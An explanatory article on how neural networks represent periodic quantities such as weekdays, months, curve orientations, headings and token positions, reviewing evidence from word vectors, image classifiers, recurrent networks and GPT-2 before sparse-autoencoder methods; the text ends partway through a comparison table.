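# Periodic and circular representations in neural networks before sparse autoencoders

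## Circular representations and how they are detected

A circular representation is a set of vectors inside a neural network that stand for the members of a repeating series, such as the days of the week, and lie in order around a closed loop. The best-known examples are the weekdays and months, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in calendar order around circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (May 2024). They found them by clustering the units of a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a network's internal vectors into parts. Researchers had already been finding periodic structure in neural networks for years with simpler tools, and how much they knew about circular representations depends heavily on what counts as finding a circle.

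A neural network works on lists of numbers, called vectors. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. The token "March" has the same embedding whether the sentence is about a month or a protest. Each layer then updates the vector based on the surrounding tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked with Pythia-70M, a small model whose activations have 512 numbers each, so every activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Nobody can view such a space directly, so much of the work of finding a circle is choosing two dimensions to look at and then checking that the circle is not an artifact of that choice.

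### The week as a rotation

Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Monday then sits at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). To move one day later, turn the plane by 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, which is multiplication by one fixed matrix:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi}{7} & -\sin\frac{2\pi}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi}{7} & \cos\frac{2\pi}{7}\end{pmatrix}.$$

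The same matrix serves for every day, including the step from Sunday back to Monday. Three days after Saturday, for instance: Saturday is at 5 × 51.4 = 257.1 degrees, three more steps add 154.3, and the total of 411.4 degrees is one full turn plus 51.4, which is Tuesday. Nothing has to handle the end of the week as a special case. (Small transformers trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around in this way, turned out to use a relative of this trick.)

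The distance between two days depends only on how many steps separate them in the weekly cycle. Adjacent days, including Sunday and Monday, are 0.87 units apart. The distance is 1.56 for days two steps apart and 1.95 for days three steps apart, which is the maximum.

Circles in real models are less even. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) took sentences that name a clock time and a day, and averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, for each weekday. Neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart.

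### Lines, helices and equidistant points

On a straight line, each of the same seven days is one unit from the next, except that Sunday is six units from Monday. A line or an open curve suits a quantity that does not repeat. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that calendar months form a circle in language models, while historical years form a smooth one-dimensional curve.

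A helix is a circle with a third coordinate that grows steadily with time, so this Monday and next Monday share an angle but sit at different heights. Engels and colleagues cite Adam Yedidia's 2023 finding that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position in the text form a helix. A helix looks like a circle when viewed along its axis, so a circle in a two-dimensional plot may be a projection of a helix, and one has to look at the remaining dimensions to find out.

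The more serious alternative is an arrangement with no order, in which every day is equally far from every other. A plane can hold at most three such points and three-dimensional space four, while seven need six dimensions. The easiest way to build the arrangement is to give each day its own coordinate, so that Monday is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. (These points have seven coordinates but lie in a six-dimensional space, because the coordinates always sum to one.) Swapping Tuesday with Friday changes none of the distances. This layout is natural for some categories, such as dog breeds, an example from Engels and colleagues, which have no inherent order. Networks are also known to tend towards it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites 2020 work by Papyan and colleagues in which the category vectors at the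 final layer of a classification network converge to this arrangement.

A model could group the seven weekday names, separate them from other words, and keep them distinct from each other without arranging them in a circle. The significant finding is therefore the calendar order of the days rather than their grouping. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes this point about the 2024 result, treating the similarity of the weekday vectors, and even their shared subspace, as unremarkable compared with their order.

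If the seven days are arranged at random around a circle, the chance that they fall in calendar order is 1 in 360. With Monday fixed, the other six days can fill the remaining places in 6! = 720 ways, but mirror images count as the same order because the plane can be viewed from either side, which leaves 360. Weisstein's *Circular Permutation* gives the general formula as $(n-1)!/2$. For twelve months, this comes to 19,958,400 orders, so the chance of calendar order is 1 in 19,958,400.

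The weekday figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It assumes that all orders are equally likely, which they are not. If Saturday and Sunday are adjacent simply because both are weekend days, only 120 orders are left. The figure also assumes a single circle, chosen in advance. Someone who looks through ten planes and reports the best has a chance of up to 1 in 36 of seeing an ordered week by luck. The result for months is much stronger, since even looking through a thousand planes would leave odds of about 1 in 20,000. Those odds rule out luck, but they don't show whether the network uses the circle or has only absorbed it from the way people write about months.

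### Visible, decodable, used

Evidence for a circular representation comes in three grades, each with different methods. The circle may be visible in a plot, the quantity it represents may be decodable from the activations, or altering the circle may change the model's output. A result can reach one grade without reaching the next.

Researchers usually look for circles by plotting activations with principal component analysis, or PCA. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the direction along which the data varies most, and the second as the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. Plotting activations on these two components reduces a thousand dimensions to a flat picture. PCA has no access to the labels, so it cannot use them to put the days in order, but people still choose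 which words to include and which components to plot. In the clusters that Engels and colleagues examined, the circle usually appeared on the second and third components, because the first tracked how strongly the features were active. Gupta and colleagues used sentences containing a clock time and a day. The first component followed the hour and the ring of weekdays lay in the next two, so a plot of components one and two would have shown the ring edge-on. Dyer and Kording warn that patterns that seem simple and intuitive after such a reduction can mislead. People are also more likely to notice a circle than a structure that needs five dimensions, because a circle fits in two and is easy to see, as Apollo Research observes.

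For decodability the standard instrument is the linear probe: a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, with the weights fitted on labelled examples to predict some property. Fit one to the names of cities with latitude as the label, and if it predicts well for cities left out of the fitting, the activations contain latitude in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A circular probe does this for two targets at once. For an activation $x$ belonging to day $k$, Engels and colleagues look for the matrix $P$ that minimises

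$$\sum \left\| P\,W x - \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)\right\|^2,$$

where $W$ first reduces the activation to its top five principal components.

They make that reduction to avoid overfitting. The seven equidistant points have no inherent order, yet for each of the 360 possible orders there is a plane onto which they project as a regular heptagon in that order. A probe using all six dimensions would therefore fit a scrambled week as perfectly as the real one. Reducing six dimensions to five gives limited protection, because a probe on five random dimensions out of the six would still recover, on average, five-sixths of the variation in its targets. Testing the probe on new sentences about the same seven days would not reveal the error either. The reduction is more effective for months, since twelve equidistant points need eleven dimensions. A circular probe that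 succeeds on weekdays is thus only modest evidence by itself. It is much stronger evidence when PCA, which does not use the labels, shows the same circle among its leading components, as Engels and colleagues found at many layers.

Another check uses neither planes nor probes. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each weekday, kept all the dimensions, and computed the shortest closed route through the seven averages. The route followed calendar order. If the averages had been equidistant, every route would have had the same length.

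Showing that a model uses a circle requires an intervention, in which the experimenter changes an activation partway through the computation, lets the network finish, and measures how the output changes. In the most common version, activation patching, the experimenter replaces the activation with one from a run on a different text. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, ran a model on a sentence in which someone gives a snack to Bob and on a copy with Vanessa in his place, then copied parts of the activations from one run into the other to see which parts shifted the predicted name. To test a circle, one can overwrite only the two circular coordinates, moving Monday's point to Thursday's position, and set everything else in the activation to its average over the prompts. If the answer changes to match, the model was using those two coordinates.

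Two studies from 2026 show how much the grades can differ. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Their circular probes recovered the circle of months at the word "August" in successive layers. Yet the model found the answer by adding six to eight and later converting the sum to February, rather than by turning August halfway round the circle. At the final token, where month and number come together around layer 18, no circle for the answer was reliably present until layers 22 to 25. When the experimenters moved the relevant part of the layer-18 activation into a plain addition problem, the model produced the ordinary sum, 14 for this question (or, oddly, 114), in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never a month.

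That result also limits what an intervention on a circle can prove. Swapping August for October in the model's activations should change the answer whether the model then rotates around a circle or adds in base ten. The swap therefore shows that the circle carries information the model needs, but not that the model computes by rotation.

The other study tests whether positions between the days on the circle encode the time of day. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases about the weather such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. They then pushed the activation up to halfway towards the next day and asked the model to predict the hour at which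 a train leaves. The prediction moved by less than 0.02 hours. Pushing the activation equally far along a direction off the circle that separates early from late moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The time of day therefore slightly affects a weekday's position on the circle, but the model uses other information to predict the hour.

Interventions can force activations into states that no real text produces. Feucht and colleagues had to steer with a scaling factor of ten before the outputs changed as intended, which they take as a sign that the altered features may not fully override the rest of the computation. Interventions are easier to trust when the changes are small and well matched and a random push serves as a control, as in the work of Gupta and colleagues.

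### Sparse autoencoders and the meaning of "before"

PCA and probes work best when the researcher already has a concept in mind and can collect examples of it. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do without that. The idea behind them is that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few of them active on any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild each activation $x$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

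$$\hat{x}=\sum_i c_i f_i,\qquad c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b).$$

Each $f_i$ is a dictionary vector and each $c_i$ is its strength, which the ReLU function keeps at zero or above. A vector and its strength together are called a latent. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Training doesn't specify what the latents should represent, so people inspect them afterwards and try to work out what makes each one active.

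Two papers established sparse autoencoders as a method for language models in autumn 2023. Cunningham and colleagues published the first in September. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) followed on 4 October with *Towards Monosemanticity*, which trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. The method was older. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, traces it to work on images from 2011 onwards, and both 2023 papers cite earlier attempts on language models, including a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues that applied a related form of dictionary learning.

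Autumn 2023 is therefore an imprecise boundary, and it is the wrong one for circles, because a latent is a single direction and a circle needs at least two. The circles became apparent only in May 2024, when Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar vectors and plotted each group. "Before sparse autoencoders" therefore covers any finding earlier than that result, as well as any later finding made without a learned dictionary. The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues derived from word co-occurrence counts in 2026 is included because it didn't use a learned dictionary.

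## Word vectors from 1997 to 2021: analogies, maps and the days of the week

Word vectors are the earliest place a calendar circle could have appeared. They are embeddings with no network on top of them. Each word has one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Researchers had such vectors from the 1990s, and by 2015 some had extracted rough maps and calendars from them.

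### From word counts to vectors

Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is the oldest of the three main methods. *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) proposed it as a theory of how people learn vocabulary from text. LSA starts with a table of how many times each word occurs in each paragraph. After some reweighting, singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. Keeping only the strongest 300 or so patterns gives each word a vector of about 300 numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

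Discarding the weaker patterns lets LSA give similar vectors to words that never appear together. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, give the example of Memphis and Nashville, which may never share a paragraph in a collection of newspapers. LSA still gives the two cities similar vectors if the paragraphs about one use much the same words as the paragraphs about the other.

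Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, gets its vectors by prediction. A window slides along the text, and training adjusts the vectors so that a word's neighbours predict the word, or the other way round. GloVe, from Pennington and colleagues a year later, skips the prediction and fits vectors to the logarithms of the pair counts. The difference is smaller than it sounds. According to Karkada and colleagues, all three methods learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. The quantity that matters is roughly the pointwise mutual information of two words $i$ and $j$,

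$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)},$$

where $P(i,j)$ is the chance of finding both words in the same window and $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are their separate frequencies. If January and February appear together four times as often as their frequencies alone would predict, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe the resulting vectors as an approximate factorisation of this table: multiply two words' vectors together, number by number, add up the products, and the total comes out close to the table's entry for that pair.

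So if word vectors contain a calendar, it comes from the pair counts.

### City maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan tested whether text that isn't about geography still contains geographic information. They took samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from 1994 to 1996, between three and five million words each, and ran LSA on each newspaper separately. They computed the cosine between every pair of 50 large American cities and applied multidimensional scaling (MDS) to the 50 × 50 table, which places the cities on a plane so that the distances between them match the similarities in the table as closely as possible. One axis of the plane correlated with longitude and the other with latitude.

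| Source of the estimate | Longitude | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Web word counts, without LSA | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 28 students in Memphis, drawing from memory | 0.81 | 0.83 |

These correlations are real, but the maps are crude. The highest correlation, 0.61, means that the text accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in longitude, while the *New York Times* correlation of 0.29 means it accounts for about 8 per cent. An MDS plot also doesn't show which way is north, because flipping or rotating it leaves every distance the same.

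The researchers worried that newspapers made the task too easy. Stories often open with a city and its state, so two cities in Tennessee would look similar just because "Tennessee" follows both. So they repeated the analysis on a Google collection of word sequences drawn from a trillion words, counting only how often two city names fell within four or five words of each other. The flat sheet now captured only 23 per cent of the variation in the table, but the correlations stayed in the same range, so neither the newspaper format nor LSA can fully explain them.

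They also checked whether any of the 300 LSA dimensions was simply longitude or latitude. The first three correlated weakly with both. Searching all 300 for the best match to longitude gave correlations of up to 0.49, but the winner was dimension 111 in one newspaper, 104 in another and 96 in the third, and the authors themselves call picking a dimension this way undesirable. The geography was there, spread over many coordinates, and it took a further step to bring it out. (Linear probes, which later researchers fitted to fixed word vectors for place and date, search all weighted combinations of the coordinates at once.)

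Two studies in 2012 extended the result to other texts. Louwerse and Benesh's *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* recovered the layout of Middle Earth from Tolkien's novels, and the other study recovered the layout of places in China and the Middle East from Chinese and Arabic text.

### Weekdays and months in order

*Time after Time in Words* (Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues, 2015) came closest to a calendar circle. It applied the same two methods to time words: direct counts from the trillion-word collection, and LSA cosines from a smaller set of texts. Louwerse and colleagues used a rank correlation to test whether the words' positions in the MDS solution followed chronological order. This correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

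For the seven weekdays, direct counts gave a rank correlation of 0.96 and LSA gave 0.89. For months the figures were 0.92 and 0.67, and for the years 1901 to 2000 they were 0.99 and 0.90. The names of American presidents came out partly in order of office, with a correlation of 0.78 from LSA but only 0.37 from direct counts. Researchers therefore knew by 2015 that calendar order could be recovered from word co-occurrence.

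The second dimension determines whether the weekdays and months also form a circle. In the tables of direct counts, one dimension captured only 42 per cent of the variation for weekdays and 65 per cent for months, while two captured 98 and 99 per cent. For weekdays, the first axis again followed the order of the week, with a correlation of 0.96, and the second separated Monday to Thursday from Friday to Sunday.

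The published results show that this arrangement isn't a circle. With seven items, a rank correlation of 0.96 means that only one pair of neighbours has swapped places. Monday was therefore at or next to one end of the axis, and Sunday at or next to the other. On an evenly spaced circle, Monday and Sunday are neighbours, and no straight axis through the circle can rank the days from Monday to Sunday with a correlation above 0.79. The LSA version of the sheet, at 0.82, is only slightly above that limit, but its second axis also split the week before Friday, and an evenly spaced circle with that split would give a much lower correlation.

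It is less clear whether the months form a ring. In the direct counts, the first axis had a correlation of 0.90 with calendar order, and the second separated October to March from April to September. A closed ring would produce these two axes, but so would an open arch with January and December at its ends, a common shape when MDS flattens a sequence that has a beginning and an end. An evenly spaced ring with this split would give a correlation a little under 0.8 on the first axis and an arch would give one close to 1, so the reported 0.90 falls between them. The authors interpreted the second axis as a contrast between colder and warmer months and did not mention a ring.

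They were testing for chronological order, so they had little reason to look for a ring. They correlated the months' positions with the numbers 1 to 12, which treats December and January as the two months furthest apart, so a perfect ring would have scored worse than a straight line.

In the LSA version, the second axis separated May from the other eleven months rather than splitting the months by season. The authors attributed this to the verb "may", and a later count supports that explanation. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) counts 19,115 occurrences of "may" and classes only 3,129 of them, about 16 per cent, as likely to mean the month.

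### Relations as fixed offsets

Word2vec drew attention to a different kind of structure. Mikolov and colleagues reported in 2013 that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is then roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. The general claim is that a relation between words corresponds to a constant offset $v$, so that $w_b - w_a \approx v$ for every pair $(a,b)$ with that relation.

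Researchers tested this with 19,544 analogies, such as "hand is to hands as rat is to rats". Korchinski and colleagues also used these analogies to test vectors built from Wikipedia. The test adds the offset between one pair of words to the first word of another pair and checks whether the nearest vector in the vocabulary belongs to the right answer. The usual explanation for the successes uses ratios of probabilities. If the probability of a context word such as "crown" or "she" changes by the same factor from "king" to "queen" as from "man" to "woman", taking logarithms turns the equal ratios into equal differences. Korchinski and colleagues derive the parallelograms from a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine. Each attribute affects the surrounding words independently, so switching one attribute moves every word by the same vector.

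*Word2vec Conjecture and A Limitative Result* (Dai, 2020) uses the days of the week, an attribute with seven values rather than two, as a counterexample to the idea that vector offsets can represent every relation between words. Dai calls this idea the "word2vec conjecture" but does not claim that Mikolov and colleagues believed it.

Suppose that "next day" is a fixed offset $v$. Go once round the week and add up the steps:

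$$(w_{\text{Tue}}-w_{\text{Mon}})+(w_{\text{Wed}}-w_{\text{Tue}})+\dots+(w_{\text{Mon}}-w_{\text{Sun}})=0.$$

If the vectors for consecutive days always differ by the same vector $v$, the seven differences around the week add up to $7v$. They also add up to zero, because each day's vector is added once and subtracted once. So $v=0$, and all seven days would have the same vector. This is true in any number of dimensions.

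Dai's theorem covers any relation that returns to its starting point after a finite number of steps greater than one. "Next month" fails after twelve and "next hour" after twenty-four. Antonyms fail after two, since the opposite of the opposite of "hot" is "hot". (The step from "man" to "woman" escapes only because it runs one way. As "the other sex", which also leads back from "woman" to "man", it would fail too.)

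The probability ratios give an intuition for the result. Suppose that each step to the next day made the word "party" 10 per cent more likely to appear nearby. Seven steps from Monday lead back to Monday, so "party" would have to be 1.95 times as likely to appear near Monday as it already is, which is impossible. If the ratio is the same at every step, it must be 1.

A rotation can represent "next day" because seven turns of one-seventh of a circle make a full turn. Dai suggests representing "next day" as multiplication by the complex number $e^{2\pi i/7}$, which is the rotation matrix $R$ of the weekly clock in another notation, and more generally representing relations as square matrices. He notes that Turney and Littman had used matrices for relations in 2005. He concludes that offsets cannot represent some relations between words, even in principle, and that an algebraic theory of meaning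 would help identify which ones. He leaves the question of how a model might learn such relations from text to future work.

The proof is correct. Dai calls the result a fundamental limitation of word2vec, but it limits only the use of a single offset for a relation. It doesn't prevent word2vec from placing seven words around a circle. On the weekly clock, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). These steps have the same length but different directions, which the theorem allows.

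The standard analogy test is therefore nearly useless for finding circles. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle, running counterclockwise from Monday at (1, 0). The question "Monday is to Tuesday as Thursday is to what?" should return Friday. But adding the step from Monday to Tuesday to Thursday's vector gives the point (−1.28, 1.22), and the nearest day is Thursday itself. Implementations usually exclude the words in the question, in which case the answer is Wednesday. Vectors that formed a perfect circle would thus have failed the question, and the result would have given researchers no reason to suspect a circle.

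### Whether anyone saw the circle

Dai asked what vectors could represent, regardless of the text they came from. The paper therefore shows that a cycle needs a rotation, but it plots no vectors and gives no evidence that trained word vectors contain such a rotation.

Other researchers did plot them, but they were mostly looking for something else. In *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, for example, Musil (2019) checked whether the leading components separated parts of speech. The first two components separated nouns, verbs and adjectives in the vectors of a translation network, but the first few components of word2vec vectors did not.

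A limited search found no report before 2024 of months or weekdays forming a circle in word vectors, though one could exist. The most likely place is *The embodiment of amodal symbolic knowledge representations* (2005), in which Louwerse, Cai and colleagues made six MDS plots of spatial and temporal words from LSA. They write that the plots reveal "previously hidden spatial and temporal relations", which could describe either a ring of months or a plain timeline. Louwerse, Cai and colleagues also list time among the subjects they tested in *Cognitively inspired NLP-based knowledge representations* (2006). But in 2015, researchers in the same line of work were still describing calendar words as a sequence with a second, seasonal axis. Karkada and colleagues, whose 2026 paper studies this geometry, credit the calendar loops to Engels and colleagues and later work, and say they were surprised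 to find the same shapes in simple word vectors. The one earlier circle they mention is in a 2019 study by Saxe and colleagues, who trained a linear network on artificial data with a built-in periodic structure rather than on text.

Before 2024, researchers had shown that text statistics put weekdays and months in order, and one of them had proved that a cyclic relation needs something like a rotation. But nobody seems to have combined these results by checking whether December joined up with January, so the case that word vectors had already revealed the calendar circle is weak. The closed ring was found in word vectors only in 2026, when Karkada and colleagues demonstrated and proved it for the months. The finding did not need new data. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* finds the months on a ring in the first two principal components, using a sample from a copy of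 Wikipedia made in March 2006, seven years before word2vec.

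## Image, navigation and language networks, 2018 to 2023: curves, headings and token positions

Researchers also found circular structure by inspection in models other than word vectors. An image classifier had neurons for successive orientations of a curve, a small network trained to track a heading represented it on a ring, and GPT-2 stored token positions along a helix. Unlike weekdays, though, curve orientations, headings and token positions are not concepts that these networks learned from text.

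### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a network from 2014 that classifies photographs into the ImageNet categories. A neuron in such a network is one number in the activation, computed separately at each position in the image. In mid-2018 Chris Olah noticed that some of these neurons formed a family, each responding to curves of a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then spent months studying the ten curve neurons in a single layer for *Curve Detectors* (2020).

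"Curve Detectors" took its main tool from neuroscience, the tuning curve, which plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus, in this case orientation. The researchers rotated photographs that made one curve neuron fire and recorded the responses of all ten. Each neuron had a bell-shaped response around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose.

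Photographs rarely contain clean curves, so the researchers also drew their own, varying the orientation and curvature. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, while colour and brightness made little difference. To check one of the ten neurons further, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly it had responded to them. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its total activation, weighted by how often each level of activation occurs. The researchers attributed much of the rest to faint curves that he had missed.

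The curve detectors do not cover all orientations evenly. There are two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which each respond to two quite different orientations, partly fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found curve features in several of the gaps. Earlier work that inspected single neurons had missed these features. One double curve neuron split into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double curve feature, which weakened as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty.

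Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, give the formal sense in which the family is circular. Write the ten responses to an image $x$ as a list:

$$f(x)=\big(\mathrm{curve}_1(x),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{curve}_{10}(x)\big).$$

If the preferred orientations were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36 degrees would move every response one place along the list, with the tenth returning to the first. Ten such rotations would restore the original list. (The term for this is equivariance: changing the input has the same effect as rearranging the neurons. Given the gaps, it holds only approximately.)

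This symmetry isn't enough to make a circle, since the seven equidistant weekdays have it too. The order comes from the overlap between neighbours. Suppose that a curve at one detector's preferred orientation gives that detector a response of 1 and its two neighbours 0.4. Turn the curve by 18 degrees, so that it falls halfway between two detectors, and both might respond at 0.8. As the curve makes a full turn, the ten responses trace a closed loop in ten-dimensional space. To recover the angle, place each detector at its preferred angle $\theta_i$ on a circle and add up the directions, weighted by the responses $a_i$:

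$$\sum_i a_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i).$$

With these made-up numbers, the sum is (1.65, 0) in the first case, which points to 0 degrees, and (1.45, 0.47) in the second, which points to 18 degrees. The sum is a circular probe whose weights come directly from the tuning curves.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah suggests that continuity of this kind is a reason to treat several one-dimensional features as one multidimensional feature. His example is a model that places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. The curve family meets this standard much better than the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and colleagues found that positions between days on that circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

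Besides curve detectors, Olah and colleagues found line detectors, which repeat after 180 degrees because a half-turn leaves a line unchanged. They also found some texture detectors that repeat after 90 degrees, and colour neurons whose preferred hues go around the colour wheel. In a set of curve neurons chosen for their clean connections, each was excited by neurons of the same orientation in the previous layer and inhibited by those of the opposite orientation. Later layers combine curves of all orientations into circle detectors.

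Cammarata, Goh, Olah and colleagues understood the wiring of curve neurons well enough to write them by hand. In their paper *Curve Circuits* (2021), the handmade neurons respond much like the learned ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

The curve code is therefore visible and decodable, and the connections suggest that later layers use it. *Curve Detectors* makes a narrower causal claim about what makes a curve neuron fire: when the researchers generated images to excite one as strongly as possible, the images always contained curves. To show directly that the network uses the code, they would have had to change the encoded orientation inside the network and check that the classification changed to match. The circular order comes from the images, since rotating a picture rotates its curves. The network was given no labels for curves, but it did not have to infer their order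 from indirect evidence such as word use.

### Networks that keep track of a heading

A head-direction cell in a rat's brain fires when the animal faces a particular direction, and different cells fire for different directions. Fruit flies have a similar system. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained an artificial network to track heading, to see whether it would arrive at the same solution.

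The task was to keep track of heading, the direction one is facing, from turning speed alone. The network was recurrent: its 100 units fed back into each other at every step, so it could hold information over time. It received the sine and cosine of the initial heading at the start of a run, then only the current turning speed at each of 500 steps of 25 milliseconds. Two outputs, each a weighted sum of the units, had to match the sine and cosine of the heading throughout. Training started from random connections and penalised both errors and high activity.

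Twelve units ended up inactive, and the other 88 fell into three groups. "Compass" units responded to heading and hardly at all to turning speed, while two groups of "shifter" units responded to heading combined with a clockwise or a counterclockwise turn. The preferred headings in each group covered the full circle about evenly. The units have no physical location, so the ring appears only when they are sorted by preferred heading. Activity then forms a bump that moves around the ring as the heading changes.

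PCA showed the same ring without any sorting. Cueva and colleagues ran 180 trials in which the network had to remember a fixed heading, and plotted the activity of all units on two principal components, which explained 91 per cent of the variance. In every trial, the activity started at the same central point and moved outwards to a place on the ring that depended on the heading.

A circle of some kind was inevitable, because a network can succeed at the task only if two weighted sums of its units' activity equal the cosine and sine of the heading. The outputs are in effect a circular probe trained together with the network. The training target did not require the circle to take up nearly all of the activity, and it did not determine how the units would connect to maintain the circle.

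Compass units excite others with similar preferred headings and inhibit those with opposite ones, which keeps a single bump of activity in place. Each clockwise shifter excites compass units whose preferred headings are slightly clockwise of its own, and each counterclockwise shifter excites those slightly counterclockwise. During a turn, one group of shifters is more active than the other and moves the bump in its direction.

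To test this account, Cueva and colleagues cut connections while the network was running. With the heading held still, they got these results:

| Connections cut | Effect on the bump and the reported heading |
|---|---|
| From compass units | The bump dissolves and the network loses the heading |
| From clockwise shifters | Both drift counterclockwise |
| From counterclockwise shifters | Both drift clockwise |
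| From both groups of shifters | The compass units keep a stable bump |

The shifters cancel each other out at rest, and the compass units can store a heading without them. During a turn, cutting the clockwise shifters impaired clockwise rotation and sped up counterclockwise rotation.

Neurons in two connected structures of the fly brain match the model's compass and shifter units in both tuning and the general pattern of connections. The authors call the comparison "largely qualitative". Fly shifters connect to compass neurons one to one, while each shifter in the model connects to many compass units. The model also contains inhibitory connections that nobody had yet observed in flies.

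This case is the strongest evidence of the three that a network uses a circle, because the lesions moved the bump and the reported heading together in the predicted directions. It is weak evidence about whether a network would form a circle on its own, since the experimenters supplied the sine and cosine at both the input and the output, and the task involved no text.

### GPT-2's position vectors

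A transformer moves information between tokens through attention, which compares the tokens' vectors and has no direct access to their order, except that in a GPT-style model each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, therefore adds a position vector to every token's embedding. The smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, one for each position in the text, with 768 numbers each. The original transformer of 2017 used fixed sine and cosine waves to encode position (Luo and Love, 2025, *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*), but GPT-2 learned its position vectors from scratch, so any waves in them come from training.

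People noticed wave patterns in the position vectors before anyone described the vectors' overall shape. A Reddit post pointed out that many of the 768 entries look roughly like sine waves when plotted against position. Lukas Finnveden noticed that the cosine similarity between two position vectors rises and falls periodically.

In 2023 Adam Yedidia explained both observations by applying PCA. An engineer, he reasoned, might reserve a single entry for position and count upwards in it, which would put all the vectors on a straight line. Instead, three dimensions held about 90 per cent of the variance in GPT-2 small, and in those three dimensions the vectors formed a helix. An idealised version has position $t$ at

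$$p(t)=(r\cos\omega t,\ r\sin\omega t,\ ct).$$

Each of the 768 entries is roughly a weighted sum of these three coordinates, and so a sine wave on a slope. Multiplying the vectors for two positions $t$ and $s$ entry by entry and adding up gives

$$p(t)\cdot p(s)=r^2\cos\big(\omega(t-s)\big)+c^2\,ts,$$

and the first term rises and falls with the distance between them. PCA tends to produce waves from any smooth sequence, so the helix plot would be weak evidence by itself. The two earlier observations are a useful check because they came from the raw entries and the full vectors.

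Yedidia looked at nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five that a Stanford group had trained on a public dataset. Eight had a clear helix, but GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, had only a faint one. The Stanford helices had more turns and were less regular, and three dimensions captured less of their variance. In OpenAI's models the helix was messy at the early positions, and leaving out the first 100 made its shape much cleaner. Yedidia could not explain these differences or why the last position was an outlier.

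Luo and Love compared more models, using the similarity between position vectors rather than PCA. These included OPT, a family trained on general text; Galactica, trained on academic papers; and CodeParrot, trained on Python code.

| Model | Similarity as the distance between positions grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Strong, regular waves |
| OPT, 350 million parameters | Waves much like GPT-2's |
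| OPT, the four other sizes | No such regular waves |
| Galactica, two smaller sizes | Waves |
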